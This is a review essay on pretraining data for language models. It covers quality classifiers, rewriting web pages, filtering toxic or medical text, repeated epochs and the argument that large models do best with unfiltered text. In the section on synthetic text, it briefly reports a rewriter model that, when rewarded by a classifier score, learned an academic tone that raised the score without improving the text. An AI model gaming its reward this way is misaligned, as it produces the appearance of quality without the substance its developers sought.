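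Filtering for one style also reduces the variety of the training text. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) notes that such classifiers may discard good text in dialect or colloquial language. They could also discard the mechanic's misspelt but correct forum post.

### phi-1, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft made filtering famous with *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). They trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 6 billion tokens of "textbook quality" web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, at the first attempt. PaLM-Coder, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters and a dataset of 780 billion tokens, solved 35.9 per cent, according to the comparison in *Dr. Boot* (2025).

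This comparison can't isolate the filter's effect, because phi-1 also learned from text generated by a stronger model, and its developers fine-tuned it on coding exercises, which resemble the test more than ordinary code does. The comparison is still good evidence that the right data can make up for a very large difference in size, at least on a narrow task.

Experiments in 2024 were better controlled. Penedo and colleagues used the same architecture and number of training tokens for every model within an experiment. They report that models trained on FineWeb-Edu, which keeps about 9 per cent of FineWeb, scored much higher on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. Li and colleagues set up a competition with a fixed training recipe, so that only the data could vary. Their own entry reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6 per cent. Most of that reduction came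 from the earlier processing steps.

Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 280 billion tokens, scored from 35 to 44 per cent on MMLU depending on the details of the filter. Guessing yields 25 per cent. The best classifier was one of the simplest: it used only words and pairs of words, but was trained on carefully chosen examples.

A DCLM model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64 per cent on MMLU. Llama 3 8B, which is of similar size, scored 66 per cent with 6.6 times the compute. Both models were trained far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, where extra text adds little, so the difference in compute doesn't mean that one DCLM token is worth 6.6 of Llama's.

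A later test better isolates the effect of the classifier. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) took 72 billion tokens that had passed the earlier DCLM steps and trained two models of 1.4 billion parameters with the same compute. The model trained on a random tenth of the text averaged 25.0 on 22 tasks, while the model trained on the tenth that the DCLM classifier scored highest averaged 28.6. Selecting with DataMan, a language model that rates text on 13 criteria, gave only 25.6, so a plausible definition of quality does not guarantee a useful filter.

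Li and colleagues also found that results from small models were a good guide to results from larger ones. Across ten ways of choosing data, scores at 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores at 7 billion, and scores at 3 billion correlated at 0.98. Ardalani and colleagues' finding that rankings change with scale can still be true, because a few clearly bad datasets produce a high correlation even if the order changes among the best two or three, which are the ones a developer has to choose between.

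Developers of open models such as SmolLM3 and EuroLLM now routinely use such classifiers, usually combined with other filters. In *GneissWeb*, Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) use several filters and stricter deduplication to produce a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. Models trained on it beat models trained on FineWeb by 2.73 points on 11 common benchmarks and by 1.75 points on an extended set of 20. If the second figure is a plain average that includes the first 11 benchmarks, the gain on the other nine was only about half a point.

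### Better scores without better prediction

Filtering web pages more strictly for resemblance to a reference set of good text can raise a model's benchmark scores while making it worse at predicting that text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025; first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*) reports this for models with 350 million parameters, using several reference sets. As the filter became stricter, scores on ARC's easier questions generally rose. For most reference sets, the models got better at predicting the good text at first and then got worse. With the strictest filters, some predicted it less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages. These results don't fully support the usual justification for a classifier, which is that excellent text is scarce and the classifier finds web pages that resemble it. If the kept pages had come to resemble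 the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting it.

The reason lies in what the classifier's score measures. An ideal classifier gives document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)]

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of such a document in the reference set and on the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. A page therefore scores highly if it is common in the reference set and also rare on the web. In this invented example, the reference set consists of three kinds of text.

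| Kind of text | Share of reference set | Share of web | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked explanations | 20% | 1% | 0.95 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 50% | 10% | 0.83 |
| Casual chat | 30% | 89% | 0.25 |

A filter that keeps the top 1 per cent of the web leaves only worked explanations. A model trained on them may do well in a science exam, but its training text contains no encyclopedia articles, which make up half of the reference set.

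Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one reference set into ten parts by score. As the filter became stricter, the models predicted the highest-scoring part better and the lowest-scoring part much worse. The highest-scoring part was also the most similar to the benchmark questions. When the researchers instead used importance sampling to select web pages that matched the whole reference set, models predicted the set better but answered fewer questions correctly.

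They also claim that filtered web text can be better than an unlimited supply of good text. The "good" text in this test was the top fifth of web pages as ranked by one classifier, and a model trained on it scored 50.1 per cent. They then used that fifth as the reference set for a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1 per cent of the web by the new ranking scored 53.8 per cent. This shows that a strict filter can beat a loose one, but it provides little evidence about books or carefully edited text, which the experiment did not include.

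Their last test uses a stricter idea of quality, in which a model trained on clean text should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does. This mostly held when the researchers made text dirty by shuffling the tokens of some documents, but not when a classifier ranked the text. The test is demanding, since a model trained on good physics textbooks would probably still predict hotel reviews worse than one trained on hotel reviews. But the result supports their view that these classifiers mainly find text that suits the benchmarks.

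Benchmarks bring human-defined structure back into pretraining, as Rogers argued. The highest scores on ARC's easier questions came from using those questions as the reference set. Models can get worse at tasks the benchmarks leave out. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier finding that aggressive filtering made models worse at a wide range of tasks, because the filter's target did not represent those tasks.

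### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

A page can contain useful information in a form that a filter rejects. Yu and Xiong trained a small language model, with 1 billion parameters in one version, to rewrite such pages. They used reinforcement learning with the reward

3 × (gain in quality) + same meaning + same structure + similar length

DataMan rates quality from 1 to 5, and each of the other terms is 1 if the rewrite passes a check and 0 if it fails. One more point of quality is worth as much as passing all three checks. Without the checks, the rewriter produced much longer text that strayed from the original, and models trained on that text did worse.

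The main experiments mixed equal amounts of original and rewritten text, using roughly the top tenth of each as ranked by the DCLM classifier. The table compares this method, RePro, with the earlier methods WRAP, which rewrites pages in the style of Wikipedia, and ReWire, which uses a model with 70 billion parameters. The scores are averages over 22 tasks.

| Model trained on the text | Original only | With WRAP | With ReWire | With RePro |
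|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 19.0 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 21.7 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.6 | 28.3 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 35.4 | 34.0 | 35.6 | 36.7 |

Almost two thirds of the selected rewrites came from original pages that the filter would have rejected. At 400 million parameters, a model trained only on rewritten text scored 20.2, compared with 19.0 for the original text and 21.7 for the mixture. Yu and Xiong conclude that rewritten text complements the original but does not replace it.

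The mixture also contained twice as much distinct text as either part, which may explain some of its lead. Doubling the original text by accepting lower-scoring pages didn't help (18.9), so quantity alone doesn't explain the lead. The study didn't train a model on twice as much rewritten text without any originals, which would have shown whether mixing the two itself helped.

Rewriting uses compute that a developer could spend on training. To account for this, Yu and Xiong trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on original text for four times as long, and it scored 27.9 against RePro's 29.7. The same model scored 28.6 with a quarter of that training, because the longer run used lower-scoring pages. The shorter run is therefore a stronger baseline, although Yu and Xiong call the longer one the strongest possible comparison. RePro beats the shorter run by about one point, so the gain is probably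 real but smaller than the equal-compute test suggests.

Synthetic text has limits. WRAP helped the smallest model and harmed the largest, perhaps because uniform rewrites lose variety that larger models could use. When Yu and Xiong rewarded the rewriter with the DCLM classifier's score instead of DataMan's, the rewriter learned to write in an academic tone, which raised the score without necessarily improving the text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz deliberately exploited this weakness. Yu and Xiong also cite work on model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models deteriorate over successive generations and lose rare knowledge. Rewriting each human-written page once is much safer, since the facts still come from the page.

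A strong rewriter may also add facts that weren't in the original text. ReWire did slightly better than the 1-billion-parameter version of RePro on world-knowledge questions in the two larger models, probably because its rewriter had learned more facts. If so, the gain came from the rewriter's training and doesn't show that the original web pages contained more than the filter found.

### Removing toxic text and unwanted abilities

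Developers also filter text to keep a model from insulting people or helping with something dangerous, but this can have side effects. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce it but also worse at recognising it. It also found that an ordinary quality filter made toxic output more likely.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether some toxic text might be useful in training. Kenneth Li also led the Othello work. The team trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, in amounts up to a quarter of the total. They then tried to make each model less toxic. The table gives the toxicity of the models' answers on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

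| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model at first but less toxic after every treatment. The benefit was large for steering and DPO but small for fine-tuning and prompting. Steering reduced toxicity most when about 10 per cent of the training text came from 4chan. Stronger steering of the C4 model still left it more toxic than the 4chan model, at 28.3, and did more damage to general prediction.

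Li and colleagues explain this by superposition. A model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction that overlaps with other features, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those features. In a tiny transformer, a rare feature became more separate from the others as its share of the data grew. The evidence from the language models is weaker, since probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on the most 4chan text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, too, a model trained on text about harmful AI behaved better after post-training than one trained on ordinary text.

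Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, had more success with removal. They tried to keep medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, because a news article about a war may contain two sentences on a disease. To find the medical tokens, they had a language model pick out about 600 sparse autoencoder features whose descriptions were medical. They labelled tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features, along with related neighbouring tokens, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels with less compute. People chose medicine as the category, but features learned by another model largely determined which tokens counted as medical.

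The more effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it. The largest model then scored near chance on two medical exams and about as well as it would have without the filtering on subjects outside biology. Its loss on medical text was what a model trained on unfiltered text would reach with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in compute. The 7,000-fold figure is rough because it appears to require extending the trend below the smallest model trained, but the exam results don't depend on it.

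After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, despite lacking medical knowledge, and it hardly ever refused ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Models trained without toxic text, by contrast, are bad at recognising toxicity, because toxic sentences mostly consist of ordinary words that the models have seen many times in other contexts.

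This explanation fits both studies. It suggests that removing text works when a developer wants a model not to know something. To stop a model from talking in a certain way, it may be better to leave some examples in and correct the behaviour later. However, relying on a model to tell familiar from unfamiliar text gives a developer only crude control. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

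## Repeating good text or admitting poorer text

The DCLM corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. Many developers go well past that ratio because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. A developer without enough good text can train on it several times, or loosen the filter and admit poorer text.

The shortage will probably get worse, because developers can buy computing power faster than people can write new text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that the internet has 200 to 500 trillion tokens of available text. Much of the web consists of copies. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the DCLM corpus draws on 20 times as many crawl files, the share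 of near-copies in it rises from 33 to 83 per cent, so the amount of distinct text grows only about fivefold.

### What another pass is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues published the classic result in 2023. Training on the same text for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on that much new text. According to Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, meaningful gains continued to roughly 16 epochs and ended at about 40. Sedova and colleagues reuse the 2023 formula for this loss of value:

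effective tokens = U × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of passes over them, and r₁ sets how slowly the value of additional passes fades. An illustrative r₁ of 15 fits the findings above. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times as much as one, ten passes 7.8 times and 40 passes 14.9 times. The upper limit is 16 times, however many passes are made.

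The earlier rule for when filtering is worthwhile did not account for repetition. The table adds repetition to the same invented example, in which a filter keeps a tenth of a 200-billion-token pool and each kept token is worth three raw ones.

| Training tokens | Passes over filtered text | Worth in raw tokens | Passes over the pool | Worth in raw tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 1 | 60 billion | 0.1 | 20 billion |
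| 200 billion | 10 | 466 billion | 1 | 200 billion |
| 1,000 billion | 50 | 926 billion | 5 | 902 billion |
| 2,000 billion | 100 | 959 billion | 10 | 1,554 billion |

Filtering was a mistake at 200 billion tokens without repetition, but when text can be repeated, the filtered text is much better at that budget, and the unfiltered pool overtakes it only at just over a trillion tokens. As the budget grows further, the filtered text approaches a ceiling of 960 billion raw tokens and the pool approaches one of 3,200 billion. With enough compute, the larger collection is therefore better unless the discarded text does harm.

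This arithmetic assumes that good and poor text lose value at the same rate. It also leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises the repeated text and gets worse at predicting other text.

### Ten passes over a strict selection

Fang and colleagues tested the second row of that table on real text. Their larger collection was RefinedWeb, cleaned with rules and a language filter, and their smaller one was the DCLM corpus, roughly the tenth of RefinedWeb that a classifier ranked highest. They trained models on the same total number of tokens, going either once through RefinedWeb or up to ten times through DCLM.

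Ten passes over DCLM beat one pass over RefinedWeb at every compute budget tested, provided that the weight decay was also adjusted. Weight decay shrinks the model's parameters slightly at each training step, which makes memorising harder. The table gives average scores on 22 tasks for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM text. With ten passes, only about 25 billion of those tokens were distinct.

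| Passes over DCLM text | Standard weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

With the standard weight decay, training for ten passes did 0.061 worse than training on fresh DCLM text. Doubling the weight decay removed more than half of that difference. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of passes, which would mean tripling it for ten passes, but in their table doubling worked better. The 22 tasks also guided the design of the DCLM filter, so they probably favour it somewhat.

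However, when the DCLM text contained too few distinct tokens for the size of the model, repeating it did worse than one pass over RefinedWeb. With repetition, better text lost its value about as fast as poorer text. Fang and colleagues expected their main result to reverse if text became much scarcer than compute, because a developer could then repeat RefinedWeb a few times as well.

In another experiment, Fang and colleagues chose the number of copies of each document by its quality score, so that the best appeared up to five times and the worst not at all. They started from 280 billion tokens that included the usual near-copies, and trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. With copies chosen by quality, the model scored 41.2 on the 22 tasks (here on a scale of 100). A model trained on a selection of distinct documents, each repeated about three times, scored 40.4,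 and one trained with the near-copies left as they were scored 34.1. Most of the improvement came from controlling the number of copies, and a little from favouring the best documents.

### When the best slice is too small

Repetition is less risky when the model reads something else in between. Sedova and colleagues ran more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, in which a scarce collection made up part of the text and an abundant one the rest. The number of passes over the scarce text is

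r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is its share of the training text, D_total is the number of training tokens and D_target is the number of distinct scarce tokens. If 50 million tokens of German make up a tenth of a 10-billion-token run, for example, the model sees each of them 20 times.

When scarce German, French or Swahili text was mixed with English, the best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20, well above the old rule of four. Sedova and colleagues attribute this to the fresh English text, which they say keeps the model from overfitting. The best number rose with the length of training. At a given length, it was lower for larger models, which memorise faster, but these models still ended up predicting the scarce text better. The researchers measured success on the scarce language, and English scores fell as German took up more of the training.

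The researchers then used a quality filter to select the scarce text, so the size of the collection depended on how strict they made the filter. The models had about 100 million parameters. When the researchers cut every selection to about 135 million tokens, so that each needed the same amount of repetition, stricter filtering always gave better results. The top 1 per cent of documents beat the top 5 per cent, which beat the top 10, which beat the top 20.

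The result changed when each band kept its natural size. The top 1 per cent had only 26 million tokens, and the best loss from training on it was 2.80 after 30 billion training tokens. The band from the 90th to the 99th percentile reached 2.33, even though it left out the very best text. A narrower band, from the 95th to the 99th percentile, had the lowest loss for the first 5 billion training tokens and then fell behind.

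With five times as much text in every band, the narrower one led until about 14 billion tokens, and with ten times as much, it led until the end of training. The right filter threshold therefore depends on how much text lies above it and how long training will last, as well as on the quality scores.

All these runs used the same standard weight decay. Fang and colleagues avoided much of the harm from repetition by raising weight decay, so the crossing points would probably have come later with a better-tuned recipe. The test text was the set of good examples used to train the quality classifier, so the strict ordering at equal size mainly confirms that the classifier finds text resembling those examples.

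### Subjects that tolerate more repetition

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, compared four subjects, each mixed with fresh web text. They gave every model the same number of training tokens per parameter, over 100, and repeated the specialist text one to seven times. The loss on new text from the same subject was lowest after these numbers of passes:

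| Subject | Best number of passes |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5–6 |
| Code | 4–5 |
| Wikipedia | 3–4 |
| Medicine | 3–4 |

The best number of passes was higher for subjects that the models predicted more accurately, with a correlation of −0.94 between that number and the lowest loss. Li and colleagues explain this as a balance between learning too little of the regularities in the text and learning too much of its accidental details, since each additional pass teaches the model more of both. A worked solution in mathematics has few accidental details, because each line mostly follows from the one before. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation rests on only four subjects, far fewer independent cases than the number of runs suggests.

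A second comparison held the total amount of specialist text fixed and replaced fresh text with repeats. Four passes over a quarter of the mathematics text were almost as good as one pass over all of it. For Wikipedia, two passes did modest damage and more than two did a great deal. The rule of four epochs is therefore an average, and the effect of repetition varies widely between sources. Repeating mathematics text hardly affected the models' predictions of scientific papers or news, so the harm stayed mostly within the subject.

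Li and colleagues also found that the best number of passes rises slightly with model size, whereas Sedova and colleagues found that it falls. Sedova and colleagues compared models at the same number of training tokens, while Li and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more. When Li and colleagues fixed the number of tokens, they too found that larger models tolerated less repetition.

However, no subject has a single best number of passes. In one of Sedova and colleagues' mixtures, a model with 101 million parameters did well with 35 passes over Wikipedia, about ten times the optimum in the table. The distinct Wikipedia text in that mixture amounted to about 0.3 per cent of the training tokens, compared with 2.5 to 10 per cent in the other study.

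The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Li and colleagues found that the earlier they began lowering it, the fewer repetitions models tolerated. Both studies kept the rate constant in their main experiments, so models in ordinary training runs may tolerate less repetition than the studies report.

### Training on everything

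For each collection, Mohri and colleagues varied model size and training length to find the lowest loss they could reach without a limit on compute. They conclude that with enough compute, "the best data filter is no data filter".

They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's raw pool of 240 trillion and applied five increasingly strict filters.

| Text | Share of the pool kept | Tokens, approximately |
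|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 670 million |
| Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Pages without much internal repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Pages that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb rules, which include the three above | 13% | 87 million |
| The full DCLM procedure | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million, 80 million, 330 million and 1 billion parameters on each collection, adjusting the weight decay as Fang and colleagues had done. They then measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of model-written texts. All three are fairly clean English, so if anything they should favour the filtered collections.

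As compute increased, the raw pool went from the worst choice to the best. With the smallest model, it never came close to matching the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes. With models of 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filters after enough training. Larger models reached that point earlier, and the largest of them, trained on the raw pool, had the lowest loss, 3.37.

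Because 14 million tokens is very little text for the DCLM filter, Mohri and colleagues also gave it 100 million, more than RefinedWeb had, and the raw pool still won. A fairer criticism is that data was extremely scarce throughout the experiment. The largest model had more parameters than the pool had tokens, and keeping that ratio with the full 240 trillion tokens would require a model of about 360 trillion parameters.

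### Random strings and shuffled words

Raw web text might give better results than filtered text only because the filters also discard some good pages. To test whether bad text itself does harm, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the pool.

The first was gibberish. The researchers made up 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. Adding this text hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but the harm shrank as models grew. When gibberish made up only 20 per cent of the pool, it helped slightly. The researchers suggest that it may have discouraged overfitting, or that short words separated by spaces resemble real text enough to be of some use.

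The second kind was real web pages with their words in random order. When trained on more than about 11 billion tokens, models with 330 million parameters did better with the pool plus shuffled pages than with the pool alone. The exception was the model given the most shuffled text, eight times the size of the pool. It was still improving when training stopped but had not caught up with the model trained on the pool alone.

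A shuffled page about France no longer states that Paris is the capital, but "Paris" and "France" still appear together on it. Such co-occurrence is enough to arrange the months in a circle, so it isn't too surprising that a large model can learn something from shuffled text.

The one measurable drawback of the shuffled pages was that models trained with them lost their advantage when predicting the first word of a document. At that point there is no earlier text to show whether the page is ordinary or scrambled. After a few words the model can distinguish the two, which suggests that large models cope with junk by identifying it.

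This may explain why noise did more damage in Subramanyam and colleagues' experiment. They put random tokens inside ordinary passages, where a model cannot treat them as a separate kind of text, and they used a small model.

### Capacity, and why false text is different

Mohri and colleagues support this explanation with a simple mathematical model. A linear network has to learn several tasks whose inputs never overlap, so that it can always tell which task it faces. Its rank, r, limits how many independent patterns it can store. The lowest error it can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is

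excess error = Σ σⱼ², summed over all j > r

where σⱼ² is the error from leaving out the j-th most important pattern.

Suppose the web consisted of parts catalogues and encyclopedia articles, each with one pattern to learn. Catalogues are so common that ignoring their pattern adds 3 to the loss, while ignoring the articles' pattern adds 2. A network of rank 1, which can learn only one pattern, minimizes its loss by learning the catalogues, even if we want it to learn the articles. Filtering out the catalogues makes it learn the articles instead. A network of rank 2 learns both patterns, so filtering doesn't help it.

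The argument explains well why junk stops harming a large model, but not why shuffled pages help, because under its assumptions learning one task never improves another.

It also depends on the model being able to tell the tasks apart, which false text prevents. A page stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen looks like one stating that it is Paris. More capacity won't help, since the two pages complete the same sentence with conflicting answers. Random strings are useless, but a model can easily recognise them, while fluent false text looks like the text it should learn from.

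Mohri and colleagues work out when a filter helps in this case. If p is the share of relevant text with the right answer, the filter lowers the penalty for the right answer by

−ln [p + (1 − p) × (share of false text kept / share of correct text kept)]

Filtering raises the share of correct text only if it keeps a smaller share of the false text than of the correct text. Suppose 90 of 100 relevant pages correctly name Paris. A filter that keeps 45 of those and one false page raises the share of correct pages from 90 to 98 per cent. A filter that keeps nine correct pages and two false ones lowers it to 82 per cent. A classifier that selects for an educational style won't necessarily keep a larger share of the correct pages than of the false ones.

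To estimate how common false text is, the researchers took questions from four subjects of the MMLU exam, searched the crawl for pages with matching keywords, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For questions on medical genetics, an average of 2.8 pages supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and zero. Most of the pages neither supported nor contradicted the answer.

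This check is reassuring but limited, because the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, and few people spread myths about the details of medical genetics. The ratio might be very different for questions about vaccines or disputed elections.

### From ten billion tokens to the whole crawl

To test whether the effect holds at larger scale, Mohri and colleagues compared the raw pool with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Larger raw pools needed much more training to overtake RefinedWeb. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion, so a pool 15 times as large required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. With an 80-million-parameter model, the raw pool overtook RefinedWeb at the smallest pool size but not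 at the largest.

They extended these trends in two ways, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four passes over the pool. Both gave about 10³⁰ FLOP as the point where training on all 240 trillion tokens would begin to beat training on RefinedWeb. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite, which took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

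The agreement between the two estimates is only limited reassurance, because they describe very different models. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on some 40 passes over the pool, or one with about 170 trillion parameters on four passes. Each fit also uses at most five points, one per model size, and some of those points depend on fitted curves. The 1-billion-parameter model's crossing on the largest sample took roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a billionth of the compute in the projection.

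A small random sample of the crawl also contains few near-copies, while the whole crawl contains a great many, so its 240 trillion tokens hold less distinct text than the projection assumes. The pool predates 2023 and contains little AI-written text, which is increasingly common in later crawls. The projection applies only to RefinedWeb's filter, not to stricter ones such as DCLM's.

All the models tested were dense, meaning they used every parameter for every token, whereas many recent systems use only some. None of the tested models went through post-training. The experiments also didn't compare training on all pages equally with training on all pages but repeating the best ones more often.

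Loss, the main measure, may also favour the raw pool. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering can raise exam scores while making a model worse at predicting good text. Mohri and colleagues report roughly the same trends on three easy benchmarks, but those results were noisy.

### Comparing the studies at the same scale

Fang and colleagues recommend repeating the best text, while Mohri and colleagues recommend keeping everything. Much of the disagreement disappears when we calculate how much distinct filtered text each model had for its size. The first row below comes from Fang and colleagues, the second from Sedova and colleagues, and the other three from Mohri and colleagues' comparison with RefinedWeb.

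| Model size | Distinct filtered tokens per parameter | Training tokens per parameter | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion | 2 | 20 | Strict filter, ten passes |
| 101 million | 0.26 | About 300 | Looser filter |
| 15 million | 5.8 | Up to 6,700 | Filter |
| 1 billion | 0.09 | From about 0.7 | No filter |
| 1 billion | 1.3 | From about 100 | No filter |

In all five cases, stricter filtering did better when the model had at least two distinct filtered tokens per parameter, and worse when it had fewer. Five cases with different filters and measures can't establish a threshold. Fang and colleagues also stopped after one pass over the larger collection, while Mohri and colleagues trained the models on both sides until they stopped improving. The first study matches the middle of the invented table above, and the second matches its last row.

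The same calculation gives a rough estimate for very large runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens would then supply 1.9 tokens per parameter and need about 11 passes. These are almost exactly the conditions under which Fang and colleagues found that repeating good text works better, though their largest runs used about 26,000 times less compute. At 10²⁹ FLOP, the same text would supply only 0.13 tokens per parameter, well inside the range where looser filters did better.

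Developers have books, code, licensed text and model-written text besides web text, and they don't all train at this ratio, so the change could come later. It could also come sooner because DCLM contains near-copies. For web text alone, repeating a strict selection looks reasonable at the scale of the largest run that Mohri and colleagues cite, but much less reasonable at a few hundred times that compute.
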